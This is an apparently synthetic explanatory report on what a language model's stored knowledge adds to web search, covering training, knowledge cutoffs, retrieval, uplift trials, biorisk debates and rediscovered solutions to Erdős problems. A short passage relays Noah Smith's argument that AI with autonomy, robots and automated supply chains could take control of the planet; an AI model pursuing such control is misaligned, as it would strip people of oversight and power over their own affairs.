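# What a language model's stored knowledge adds to web search and retrieval

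## People with search engines and models with stored knowledge

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Developers train it on trillions of words of human writing, which produces a large file of numbers called weights, or parameters. The weights retain some of the information in that writing, so a model with no internet connection can usually give the correct boiling point of ethanol. Stored knowledge, which researchers call parametric knowledge, is whatever a model can produce from its weights alone, without supplied documents or tools.

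Anyone with a web browser can read much of the text a language model was trained on. A person who can already search the web, borrow books and query databases might therefore gain a great deal from the model's stored knowledge, a little convenience, or nothing; it is not obvious which. The benefit may well differ between novices and specialists, and it may change now that models can run searches themselves.

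### An unfamiliar project

Consider a farmer who wants to generate electricity from a stream on her land and has never built anything of the kind. The available power follows a short formula,

P = ρ g Q H η,

where ρ is the density of water, g the acceleration of gravity, Q the flow, H the height through which the water falls and η the efficiency of the equipment. A stream that delivers 20 litres a second down a drop of 10 metres carries about 2 kilowatts, and equipment that is 60 per cent efficient would turn this into about 1.2. The formula is the easy part. She also has to think about dry summers, friction in the pipe, what the generator does when nobody is drawing power, and the permission of whoever regulates rivers in her country.

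Suppose first that she has only a search engine. She types a few words about electricity and streams, and gets a list of links, perhaps to equipment sellers, a hobbyists' forum and a government guide. She learns from these that engineers call the drop "head" and the supply pipe a "penstock", and she searches again with better words. Each page covers part of the job, and where two disagree she has to decide between them. She ends up with a folder of pages with authors and dates.

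With a model that cannot search, she can describe the stream in her own words and ask what she has overlooked. One answer may draw on hydrology, pipe engineering and electrical control. If she adds that she has a hundred metres of pipe 8 centimetres wide, the model can work out that the pipe is too narrow to carry that flow down that drop. But she gets no source pages to check, and a wrong figure reads as smoothly as a right one. If the licensing rules changed last month, the answer will probably describe the old ones.

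A model that can search may fetch the current rules and give her links to them, while still relying on its stored knowledge for the engineering and to decide what to look up.

### How a search engine works

A search engine answers queries from an index built in advance. Google, in a guide for website owners, divides the work into crawling, indexing and serving results. Crawlers are automated programs that download pages. They find new addresses largely by following links from pages they have already visited, because the web has no central register, though site owners can also submit lists. Crawlers miss some pages because the owner forbids crawling or requires a login.

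Google's software then analyses the text, images and video on each page, groups pages with similar content and picks one to represent the group. It also records signals such as the page's language and usability. Google does not guarantee that it will index any given page. When someone types a query, the software finds matching pages and ranks them by hundreds of factors, which can include the searcher's location, language and device. For example, a search for bicycle repair shops gives different results in Paris and Hong Kong.

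Google likens its search index to the one at the back of a book, with an entry for every word on every page it covers. It spans hundreds of billions of pages and takes up well over 100 million gigabytes. As with a book's index, the user must have a word to look up and must then do the reading. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for work on neural networks, told the comedian Jon Stewart in an October 2025 interview that older keyword search would miss a highly relevant document if its author had used different words from the searcher's (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025). Search engines now match more loosely, but the searcher still needs some idea of what to ask for.

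### How training leaves knowledge in the weights

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* explains training with the sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___." Early in training, the model fills the gap more or less at random. The training program adjusts the weights slightly to make a fitting word more probable, and repeats this over an enormous number of sentences. Many of these adjustments capture grammar and common phrasing, but predicting the next word well often requires knowing a fact. To complete "Dante was born in", for example, a model needs weights that favour "Florence". *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a closed-book test, meaning one without search or documents, in which researchers blank out a word in sentences like this and check how highly the model ranks the correct answer.

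A language model recalls a fact by computing it from its weights, which contain no sentence about Dante that someone could find and read. Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied this computation in *From Parameters to Answers*, using questions such as which continent Kenya is in. The question passes through a series of processing layers, 36 of them in Qwen-2.5-3B, a small model that they examined closely. Part of the model's internal state specifies which country the question concerns. When the researchers reversed that part as it passed through the layers, they changed both the continent information that formed later and the model's answer.

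OpenAI says its models keep no copies of the text they train on, but it acknowledges in another document that models may occasionally repeat widely quoted passages. Researchers have tried to measure how much of the text survives, and how closely it matches the original, by treating models as a form of compression.

A fact recalled from a model's weights normally comes without provenance, a record of its source. Stored knowledge also has a training cutoff, a date after which the training text contains little or nothing. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* warns users that Claude models may lack accurate information about later events. Coverage of the last months before a cutoff is also thin, because people keep writing about an event for months after it happens. Anthropic therefore publishes a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date up to which a model's knowledge is fullest.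 Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists this date as February 2025 for Claude Haiku 4.5, whose training data runs to July 2025.

Recent models can be released soon after their knowledge cutoff. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026 with a cutoff of June 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a cutoff of April 30, 2026 for the model of that name. A newer model does not necessarily have newer knowledge. Anthropic lists the same June 2026 cutoff for Claude Fable 5.2. Even a three-month gap matters for questions about prices or regulations, though it hardly matters for questions about friction in pipes.

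### Models that can search

Developers can get around the cutoff by giving the model documents. A retrieval-augmented model receives passages that a search program has fetched for the question and, as *Co-LMLM* (2026) describes it, conditions its output on them. The input can be as simple as three numbered documents followed by the question, as in one template from *AdaSearch* (2025). *In-Cell Learning* (2026) explains that retrieval places the knowledge in the context, the text that the model processes before it answers, rather than in the weights, which stay the same.

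In the simplest version, the fetching happens once, before the model produces anything. *AdaSearch* is about models that decide for themselves whether to search. The model outputs either a search query or a final answer, each between its own pair of markers. If it outputs a query, the surrounding software runs the search, adds the results to the context and runs the model again. If the output fits neither form, the software inserts a reminder of the format. A deep research agent repeats a loop like this many times, searching and reading before it writes an answer or a report. Developers have usually added search after a model's main training or only when it answers. *Search From the Start* (2026) describes a model that learns during its main training to fill gaps in its stored knowledge by searching.

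Search remains a separate tool in many products. According to Anthropic's *Models overview*, an organisation's administrator can disable web search on Anthropic's platform. The same model can therefore work with or without search, which makes it possible to study what search and the model's stored knowledge each contribute.

### The claim that models repeat what is already public

On the sceptical view, a model adds at most convenience to web search. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, took this view in a January 2024 interview with TIME, when asked whether openly released models might help people who would misuse them. He brought up a new report on models and bioweapons by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and argued that such worries were misplaced because models train on public data and cannot invent new things. They regurgitate roughly what they were trained on, he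 said, "which means you can get it from Google." Stewart made a similar point in lay terms when he told Hinton that AI seemed to him "a slightly more flattering search engine".

LeCun's premise about invention has turned out to be wrong. In his Noahpinion essay *Superintelligence is already here, today*, the economics writer Noah Smith cites language models' original proofs of problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős had left open. But LeCun's argument could still hold without that premise, because the farmer does not need anything invented, and neither would most people who set out to misuse a model.

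Searchers can't always find information that is public. A page may be missing from the index, rank so low that nobody opens it, or appear only for a query they would never think to type. Some training data also isn't public. OpenAI's listed sources include material from third-party partners and information supplied by users, human trainers and researchers. This doesn't show that a model adds much to search, but it does mean that we can't settle the question by pointing out where the training data came from.

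LeCun limited the claim to the systems of the time and called future ones "a different story". In the same interview, he predicted that people would stop using search engines and ask AI assistants instead, which would become the repository of all human knowledge, so the convenience would be considerable. He was still sceptical of language models in April 2026, when he told an audience at Brown University (2026) that they manipulate language without being able to predict the outcome of their actions. This criticism is about acting in the world, not about whether Google holds the same information.

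Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives a clear reply to the sceptical view. The company argues that the web is full of contradictory and misleading material, and that a website cannot help in real time when someone gets stuck in a complicated process. It says a sufficiently advanced model might point people to reliable information, help them as they work, and supply tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that skilled people use but seldom write down.

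Only some of this concerns stored knowledge. Patient help with a problem also depends on reasoning and conversation, and a model with modest stored knowledge and good documents might provide it. Tacit knowledge is more contested. LeCun told TIME that the vast majority of human knowledge is not expressed in text, which would put it beyond the reach of a model trained on text. But Cunningham (2023) suggested in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* that if a model can accurately predict people's judgments, its weights in effect contain the tacit knowledge behind them, even if nobody wrote it down. How often models can predict judgments that accurately is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between diagnosing a fault from a description and handling a pipette.

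### The claim that breadth is itself superhuman

Hinton has argued nearly the opposite of LeCun's view. In May 2023, he told the BBC that many copies of one model can learn separately and share what they learn instantly, as if 10,000 people all learned whatever any one of them found out (Fortune, 2023). He said this is how chatbots "can know so much more than any one person". Another Fortune article (2023) reported his estimate that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, knew "hundreds of times more" than any single human. He was more measured about the depth of models' knowledge in 2025, when he told Stewart that they were "not very good experts at everything" and guessed that a friend who knew a subject well would still be a little better.

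Smith goes further, arguing that a person can master one or two complex subjects, whereas an AI can be an expert in all of them at once. This is one of his reasons for saying that superintelligence already exists. He expects mainly scientific benefits, because researchers take longer and longer to learn their own fields and have little time left for others. One of his readers, a theoretical physicist, described asking a model whether a concept existed in other disciplines and getting back a list of fields with each field's name for it. A keyword search would handle that request badly, since the physicist did not have the other names.

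However, Smith's argument groups stored knowledge with other abilities. He also credits AI with reading an entire scientific literature in minutes, which a system can do by processing documents very fast, without having their contents in its weights.

Both claims can be true, because Hinton and Smith compare the model with what one person remembers, while LeCun compares it with what a person can look up. LeCun calculates that a typical model in early 2024 was trained on about 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text, which a human would need 170,000 years to read. Google's index is 10¹⁷ bytes or more, some 5,000 times larger, though it also covers images and video. A model could easily have broader knowledge than any living person and still add little for somebody with a good search engine and enough time. The model's value to the farmer is its marginal value, the gain from adding it to the resources she already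 has.

### Why the answer matters

The dispute has mattered most in practice in arguments about misuse. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei argues that killing on a large scale takes both motive and ability, and that people with the training to release a plague have so far rarely wanted to. A model that walks an untrained person through the process would give that ability to people who have the motive. If everything useful were already on Google, they would have had the ability for years and models would change nothing. Amodei recalls sceptics saying in 2023 that it was all on Google, and replies that this was never true, because genomes are freely available but certain key steps and much practical know-how are not. He also says that his concern goes beyond static knowledge, and compares the help he has in mind to technical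 support that lasts for weeks or months.

This disagreement affects both spending and policy. Anthropic runs classifiers, programs that detect and block output related to bioweapons, and Amodei puts their cost at close to 5 per cent of the total cost of running some models. That spending would achieve very little if LeCun's claim held for current systems. Deciding whether to release a model's weights is harder, because a company cannot recall them once people have downloaded them. LeCun made his remark about Google while defending Meta's practice of open release. By July 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was writing about "novel safety concerns" and being careful about what to open-source, according to Fortune (2025). In August 2026 he said that the company would resume releasing some open models, as Axios reported in *Zuckerberg* (2026).

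Breadth of knowledge also matters to arguments about how powerful advanced AI could become. Smith argues that AI would not have to beat humans at every cognitive task to take control of the planet, just as humans overtook animals with better short-term memory or hearing. He would bet that today's AI could do it if it had lasting autonomy and memory, capable robots and a fully automated supply chain for AI. If knowing many fields at once is a superhuman ability, AI already has part of what it would need.

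How much a model's stored knowledge adds depends on who is using it. A government or large company already employs virologists, engineers and lawyers, so a model that stores knowledge of all their subjects mostly saves it the trouble of getting them to work together. An individual has no staff to consult. Amodei expects that the actors who use AI to seize power will probably be large and established, and for them the number of copies they can run may well matter more than what each copy has stored.

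## What marginal value means and how to measure it

A model's marginal value is the difference it makes to someone's chance of success. Write p(R) for the probability that a particular person completes a particular task in a fixed time with a set of resources R. The marginal value of a model M to that person is then

V(M | R) = p(R + M) − p(R).

The answer depends on everything the formula holds fixed. The farmer might fail to design a working system in an afternoon of searching but succeed over a winter of evenings, so a model would add less over the longer period. It would probably add even less if she were an electrical engineer. Practice with models matters too. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers who run trials of people working with AI. One expected a complete novice to generative AI to gain little from it, but thought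 the same person might succeed after six months of learning to use it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers a template for stating each result with its population, task, comparison condition and study period.

Marginal value differs from absolute ability, which is how often a model succeeds on its own. A model can solve nearly every problem on an exam and add nothing for a person who would have solved them anyway, or who ignores its answers. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that models working alone often outscored the novices using them. Marginal value can be negative if a model's confident wrong answer leads someone away from a right one.

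Marginal value also differs from the total value of the information a model supplies. *Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) defines the value of information as the average improvement it brings to a decision. The farmer can't size her equipment without the formula for hydropower, so the formula has a high total value to her. But she would find it with one search, so a model that supplies it adds almost nothing.

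### A worked example

Suppose that researchers give a hard task to four large groups of similar people, with the same deadline. One group has neither resource, one has web search, one has a closed-book model and one has both. These are invented success rates:

| | No model | Closed-book model |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 5% | 45% |
| Web search | 25% | 55% |

The model adds 40 percentage points for people who have nothing else, and 30 for people who already have search. Search adds 20 points for people who have nothing else, and 10 for people who already have the model. The standard measure of how two treatments combine is their interaction. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* (Walter and Belo, 2023) gives it as the rate with both treatments, minus the rate with each one alone, plus the rate with neither. Here it is 55 − 25 − 45 + 5 = −10 points.

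If the interaction is negative, the resources are substitutes, which means that each is worth less to someone who has the other. They are only partial substitutes in this example, because each still adds something. If search added nothing for people with the model, the last group would have scored 45 per cent. Chen and Waggoner give the example of a commuter who wants to know whether it will rain. A barometer reading is probably worth less to her once she has seen the clouds.

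Search and the model can be substitutes without containing the same information. Of every 100 people, 5 succeed unaided. Search alone helps 20 of the remaining 95 succeed, and the model alone helps 40 of them. If these effects were independent, some people would succeed with either one, and about 57 per cent of the group with both would succeed, which is close to the 55 in the table. Most of the minus 10 therefore arises because nobody can succeed twice at the same task, so the figure is weak evidence of how far the model's knowledge overlaps with the web.

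Resources can also be complements, meaning that they are worth more together than the sum of their separate values. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) gives an extreme example, equivalent to asking whether two coin tosses matched. Seeing both coins gives the answer, but seeing only one doesn't help. A closed-book model and a search engine might behave a little like this when the farmer needs a permit, because the model could supply the permit's name and the search engine could find the current rules. Chen and Waggoner show that, apart from trivial cases, no pieces of information are substitutes for every decision. Search and stored knowledge are probably no exception, so an interaction measured on one task shouldn't be assumed to hold for another.

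Measuring interactions also requires large samples. With 100 people in each of the four groups, the 30-point gain on top of search would have a standard error of about 7 points, so a trial would very likely detect it. The estimate of the interaction combines the errors of all four groups, so its standard error would be nearly 9 points, almost as large as the interaction itself. Researchers would need nearly 600 people per group to detect it reliably. Among the studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, the median sample was 110 participants in total.

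### Differences, ratios and the ends of the scale

A model's marginal value can look small or large depending on whether it is measured as a difference or a ratio. For people who already have search, the invented model raises success from 25 to 55 per cent, which is a gain of 30 percentage points, or 2.2 times as many successes. For people without search, it raises success from 5 to 45 per cent, which is a gain of 40 points, or nine times as many successes. Having search therefore reduces the model's value by a quarter if we compare differences, but by more than half if we compare ratios.

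Both have done the arithmetic correctly. In an example from the tutorial *Methods in causal inference. Part 2*, a treatment raises an outcome from 5 to 10 in one group and from 15 to 20 in another. The effect is the same in both groups by difference, but by ratio the outcome doubles in the first and rises by a third in the second. As Walter and Belo point out, if two treatments do not interact on one scale, they must interact on another. In the worked example, the last group would reach 65 per cent if the two resources did not interact by difference, and an impossible 225 per cent if they did not interact by ratio.

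Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet. This figure is a ratio of odds, where the odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, which is an increase of 12 points, or roughly three and a half times as high. All three descriptions are correct, but a reader who sees only "4.16 times" can't tell that the novices with models still got most answers wrong.

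The difference is usually more useful, because multiplying it by the number of people who try gives the number of extra successes. The ratio is useful when nobody knows how many people try. For example, if some kind of attack now succeeds about once in fifty years, and a model makes each attempt ten times as likely to succeed, the attack will succeed about once in five years if the number of attempts stays the same.

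Both measures can fail when a task is too easy or too hard. If 95 per cent of people succeed with search, even a perfect model can add only 5 percentage points, which is called a ceiling effect. Anthropic may have encountered this in 2024, when it gave eight people basic laboratory protocols, some with a version of Claude and others with only the internet. It saw no evidence of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, so there was little room for the model to help.

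A floor effect is the reverse. If nobody finishes a ten-step task, the measured gain is zero, even if people with the model reached step nine and the others stopped at step two. Some researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues recommend scoring each step separately, which recovers some of the lost information. Very low success rates also make small trials uninformative. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) suggests at least 100 people in the AI group as a starting point for detecting successes that occur about 1 per cent of the time. Even with 100 people, the chance that nobody in the group succeeds is more than one in three.

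### Why uplift is not the value of stored knowledge

Uplift is the gain in a person's performance from access to a model, measured against the internet baseline, meaning people who may use ordinary web search and online sources but no language model. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, OpenAI has used the word differently, for improvements between versions of a model, with no human participants. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) quotes a definition close to the one here, comparing access to a model with "status quo tools" such as internet search.

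Access to a model gives people reasoning, explanation and patient help as well as stored knowledge. Paskov and colleagues add that trials usually test a whole product, including its hidden instructions, safety filters and auxiliary tools. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, the people with models could also use Gemini Deep Research, a Google system that searches the web and writes reports, up to once an hour. Better searching may therefore explain part of their advantage over the internet group.

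We can't tell from the participants' accounts which kind of help produced the gains. When asked which was most useful, 35 per cent chose conceptual explanation, 25 per cent finding information and only 12 per cent error detection. But after comparing the two groups' written responses, Zhang and colleagues concluded that correcting major errors might explain the gains better than explanation or information gathering. Expectations may also contribute, because people know whether they are using a model and there is no placebo for one.

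Even the closed-book model's 30 points in the worked example come partly from reasoning and explanation, so an uplift figure doesn't measure the value of stored knowledge alone. That value could also be higher than the figure, because people may fail to draw out information the model could have provided.

### Comparisons that isolate stored knowledge

Researchers can get closer by testing models without human participants and changing one thing at a time. The simplest way is to test the same model with and without tools. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a study of search agents, did this with the same answer format and number of attempts in both conditions. The closed-book score measures how well the model does with stored knowledge and reasoning alone, and the gain from tools is the marginal value of search to the model. But this report is about the marginal value of stored knowledge to a system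 that can already search. Researchers have no easy way to measure that directly, because they would have to remove the knowledge and leave the reasoning intact.

Comparing a small model with a large one, each using the same search tool, is a rough substitute. Larger models tend to store more and reason better, so a gap between the two may reflect knowledge, reasoning or both. One way to separate these is to give both models the documents that contain the answer. Suppose the large model then leads by 10 points, but leads by 20 when each has to find the documents itself. The first 10 points probably come from reading and reasoning, which leaves at most about 10 for stored knowledge and skill at searching. Size is also an unreliable guide to what a model knows, so it is safer to measure closed-book performance than to infer it from the number of parameters. The smallest open model in *LiveBrowseComp*,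 with 230 billion parameters, had the highest closed-book score on an older set of search questions, ahead of models several times its size.

Comparing a model's scores on questions about facts from before and after its training cutoff is a cleaner way to measure what stored knowledge adds, because the model's reasoning and search tool stay the same. *LiveBrowseComp* contains 335 questions that depend on facts less than 90 days old when its developers wrote them, and leaves out events that made headlines around the world. Newer questions might be harder, so the researchers also gave old and new questions to people who could use only web search. They solved 30 per cent of the old set and 31 per cent of the new one. Models with search did much worse on the new set than on the old, which suggests that stored knowledge contributed a good deal to their scores on the old set.

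Even this comparison removes only part of what a model knows. A model that has never seen a particular software flaw still knows what such flaws are, how databases list them and which words to search for, so the drop in its score probably understates the total contribution of stored knowledge. These tests also cover only models that run their own searches, so they don't measure how much a person with a browser would gain.

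### Which baseline to use

The internet baseline used to match how most people looked things up. Search engines now show AI-written answers with their results, so researchers have to create that baseline, for instance by sending participants to a results page without AI-written answers. They could instead compare a model with the web as people now find it, or with the best model already available.

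Anthropic argues for comparing a model with the most easily accessible alternative, which it took in 2025 to be the internet. Under the same rule, today's baseline would include the AI answers that search engines show. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses a fixed date instead. A model meets one of its thresholds for biological and chemical risk if it gives novices meaningful help relative to unlimited use of the tools available in 2021, the year before ChatGPT's release.

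Comparing a model with existing ones has become common in decisions about release. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) proposed judging models with downloadable weights by their marginal risk, the risk they add to that of existing technologies, but found too little research to estimate it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools and proprietary models. Some companies' policies allow them to weaken protections if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones, according to GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*.

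This is reasonable, because a second source of the same help may add very little. But the increments accumulate. Suppose people with the web alone succeed 25 per cent of the time, and each of five successive models adds 6 points to the one before. Each release looks unimportant by itself, but together they raise the success rate to 55 per cent. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares this to boiling a frog, and recommends setting a stable limit on tolerable risk before measuring increments against it. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers' policies were inconsistent about which kind of baseline they used.

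The right baseline depends on the decision. Someone deciding whether to pay for a model should compare it with the web as it is, including free AI answers. A developer deciding on a release needs to know what that release changes, but should also report the gain over a fixed baseline without AI to show the total. The web without AI is the best baseline for measuring what stored knowledge adds to search. AI answers on results pages draw partly on a model's stored knowledge, so including them in the baseline would subtract some of the contribution being measured.

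That baseline is getting harder to maintain. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expects cheating to be a bigger problem than in drug trials, where the control group probably can't get the drug. Even participants who follow the rules may have spent years learning from models before the trial.

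## Public information that nobody thinks to search for

People who argue that a model adds nothing because everything is already on the internet assume that a search can reach the information because it is public, that someone who needs it will find it, and that whoever finds it will know what to do with it. The conclusion depends on all three assumptions, but LeCun's remark about Google supplies only the first.

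A search for public information can fail often even when each step is fairly reliable. Suppose searches can reach 80 per cent of the public facts that bear on a project, the searcher finds 80 per cent of those, and she understands 80 per cent of what she finds well enough to use it. She ends up with about half the facts (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51). If the project needs all of ten particular facts, it will almost certainly stall.

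Information can also be public without anyone knowing it. Wilson (1977), in *Public Knowledge, Private Ignorance*, observed that a discovery made a century ago may still count as part of what is known about the world, even if nobody now alive has looked at the records of it. Davies (1989), in *The Creation of New Knowledge by Information Retrieval and Classification*, added that a hypothesis may have been refuted in a journal its believers never read, or that two published findings may together imply a conclusion nobody has drawn. In the second case, both findings can be on the web without any page stating the conclusion.

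A search can fail at the first step, when the searcher has to decide what to type. Even with a good query, some public text isn't indexed, and reading and checking the results takes time.

### Asking for what one does not know

In Plato's dialogue *Meno*, Meno asks Socrates how he will look for something when he has no idea what it is, and how he would recognise it if he found it. Socrates restates this as the dilemma that people don't need to search for what they already know and can't search for what they don't know, because they don't know what to look for.

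Few real searches are that hopeless. Someone who has forgotten the capital of Mongolia knows it is a city and which country it is in, so they know what to search for. The farmer with the stream is worse off in her first hour. She knows she wants electricity, but not that a narrow pipe can restrict the flow, so she doesn't think to look up pipe friction, and her search results may not mention it.

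The information scientist Nicholas Belkin built a theory of retrieval around this difficulty in 1980. He described an "anomalous state of knowledge", in which a person senses a gap in what they know about a problem but can't specify what would fill it. An ordinary retrieval system requires them to specify it. *ASK for Information Retrieval*, by Belkin, Oddy and Brooks, describes the design of an interactive system that would instead represent the structure of the person's anomalous state and try several retrieval strategies to resolve it. A conversation with a language model can help the farmer in a similar way.

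People also distort their questions to suit the system, so some of what they want is lost before the search begins. *Investigating the Anomalous States of Knowledge Hypothesis in a Real-Life Problem Situation* (2005) describes how users put a need to a librarian or a database in "compromised" language because they expect the request won't be processed unless they code it appropriately.

Even a person who knows exactly what they want may not know what other people call it. Furnas, Landauer and Gomez measured this in *The vocabulary problem in human-system communication* (1987) by studying the words people spontaneously chose for things in five domains. In every domain, the chance that two people favoured the same word was below 20 per cent. In simulations where a system's designer gave each item a single name, users' attempts failed 80 to 90 per cent of the time in many common situations.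 Accepting many names for each item improved success rates three to five times, according to a passage that Patrick Durusau quotes on his blog.

Web search handles a poor choice of words better than the systems of 1987 did, because an engine indexes every word on a page and the searcher can try again. If each word she tried had an independent 15 per cent chance of matching the one she needs, five different words would give her a 56 per cent chance of at least one match (1 − 0.85⁵). A hydropower engineer has five words for what she is looking for, but a beginner may have only one, so the vocabulary problem is worst for novices and for specialists searching outside their own field.

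### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, introduced the phrase "undiscovered public knowledge" in 1986. His first example was about Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold constricts the small blood vessels of the fingers so strongly that blood almost stops flowing.

*EpiphaNet*, a paper about a later discovery tool, reconstructs Swanson's search. It starts with the medical literature on Raynaud's, where a few reports mention that patients have unusually viscous blood and stiffer red cells. The next step is to look at articles on blood factors, particularly those whose titles do not mention Raynaud's. Some of these show that dietary fish oil makes blood less viscous and red cells more flexible. Together, the two sets of articles imply that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's. The actual discovery was probably less tidy, since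 *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* notes that Swanson did not use this kind of open-ended procedure in his early examples.

Swanson drew on 25 articles that connected fish oil to certain changes in the blood and 34 that connected those changes to Raynaud's, but nobody had published the link between fish oil and Raynaud's. Swanson and Smalheiser (1996), in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, call two literatures "noninteractive" if neither cites the other and no article cites them together. These two literatures were noninteractive, so researchers could not have got from one to the other by following references, as they usually do when exploring a subject. A search for "fish oil" and "Raynaud's" together would have found no article proposing the treatment, and only someone who already suspected the link would have tried that search.

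In a letter to a journal, *Absence of Citations Can Be Valuable Clue*, Swanson (1989) advised researchers to guess at a link between two literatures and then count how many other articles cite both. If many do, somebody has almost certainly noticed the connection, but if hardly any do, the idea may be new and worth pursuing.

A trial partly supported the fish oil hypothesis. In *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), researchers randomly assigned 32 patients to take 12 capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil, then timed how long their fingers withstood cold. In the fish oil group, the median time before an attack rose from about 31 minutes to 47 after six weeks. Among patients whose Raynaud's had no underlying disease, the researchers could no longer provoke an attack in 5 of 11 on fish oil, compared with 1 of 9 on olive oil. Patients whose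 Raynaud's came from another disease did not benefit. Swanson and Smalheiser count fish oil as a successful prediction, but the trial was small. The researchers said they tested fish oil because its fatty acids improve blood vessels' response to a poor blood supply, so they may have had the idea independently.

By 1996 Swanson and Smalheiser had seven examples. One linked magnesium deficiency to migraine through eleven indirect connections, and more than a dozen research groups later reported either a deficiency in patients or a good response to supplements. Doctors had evidence that the drug indomethacin might protect against Alzheimer's disease, but an indirect link in another example suggested that it could also worsen patients' cognitive problems.

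Nobody has found a routine way to make such connections. Swanson and Smalheiser wrote a program called ARROWSMITH that takes the article titles from two literatures, discards about 5,000 uninformative words and lists the remaining words they share. A person then has to decide which shared words are meaningful, which Swanson and Smalheiser wrote takes a high level of subject expertise. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* reports a computer ranking of all the implicit links for Raynaud's by number of shared connections, in which fish oil came 1,025th. Magnesium came 166th for migraine. In an essay for the OECD, Smalheiser, Hahn-Powell and colleagues count roughly 25 specific hypotheses published by the main groups in the field, and say that biomedical researchers have made limited use of the tools even though many are free.

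A language model trained on both literatures retains something of each in the same weights, so nobody has to fetch them separately. The model may still not make the connection, or may not mention it to someone who asks only about cold fingers. Fish oil is no longer a fair test of this, because every large model has probably been trained on articles about Swanson's discovery.

### Lost solutions to Erdős's problems

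A better test came from mathematics. Paul Erdős posed many problems in papers spanning decades, and in early 2024 the mathematician Thomas Bloom set up a website to collect them. At the end of October 2025 it listed 685 of 1,105 problems as open. The Decoder reported that "open" meant only that Bloom did not know of a solution. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) describes the label as roughly a sign that at least one professional mathematician had searched the internet for a solution and failed to find one. The list was therefore a natural experiment on whether experts with a strong interest in an answer find it when it is public.

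Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia, gave OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro a screenshot of Problem 339, which concerns the whole numbers that can be written as sums of members of a given set. The model found a published solution on the first query. Sawhney and Mark Sellke of OpenAI then ran GPT-5 on every problem listed as open and told it to search the internet for a solution or partial progress. They located published solutions to ten problems and noteworthy partial results on ten more. They saw no invented references, though the model sometimes overstated partial progress.

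The papers had escaped notice for different reasons. Erdős had raised Problem 339 in a 100-page paper with many other problems and about 700 citations, far too many to sort through for one question. The solution to Problem 515, about integrals along a path to infinity, was in a 1984 paper that mentioned neither Erdős nor the problem. It proved a more general result about subharmonic functions, and to see that it applied, a reader had to know that the logarithm of the function in Erdős's question is subharmonic. The answer to Problem 1043 was in a side comment between two theorems in a 1961 paper, which even a professional reviewer had overlooked, and most of the proof was in an earlier article in German.

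For Problem 750, the relevant paper, published in 1982, implied a partial result without stating it. Erdős had asked about graphs, networks of points and links, in which every small piece contains a large set of points with no links among them. The paper showed how to divide almost all the points of each piece into two sets, each with no links among its points. The larger set must contain nearly half the points, which gives the partial result. GPT-5 supplied this short step without being asked. A searcher who found the paper but missed the step would have put it aside.

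Sellke had written that the problems were "listed as open", but Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" and explained that GPT-5 had found references he did not know about. Weil deleted the post. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, concluded that the model had simply scraped answers off the internet. Weil's claim was false, but Olson's description omits that mathematicians had searched the same internet without success.

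### Whether memory or search did the work

The model found the solutions on the web, where it had instructions to look, so we can learn little about closed-book recall from this episode. But it also had to turn a problem into useful queries and recognise an answer written in unfamiliar terms. For Problem 515, it needed to know some complex analysis before any search could help. Sawhney and Sellke don't report a run without search or a comparison with a less knowledgeable model, so we can't say how much of the success came from stored knowledge.

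Memory probably played a larger part in another case that Bubeck and colleagues describe. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 about a question in coding theory that had interested them for years. After several faulty arguments, it produced an elegant proof of one half of the answer, and they worked out the other half themselves. They then learned that the mathematician Noga Alon had published the full answer almost three years earlier, with the same proof of the first half. They believe that the model reproduced Alon's proof without identifying its source. The model could conceivably have derived the proof itself, since the argument rests on a classical theorem. Either way, they had no source for the proof and nearly mistook a known result for a new one. GPT-5 Pro did name Alon's paper in response to a fresh query.

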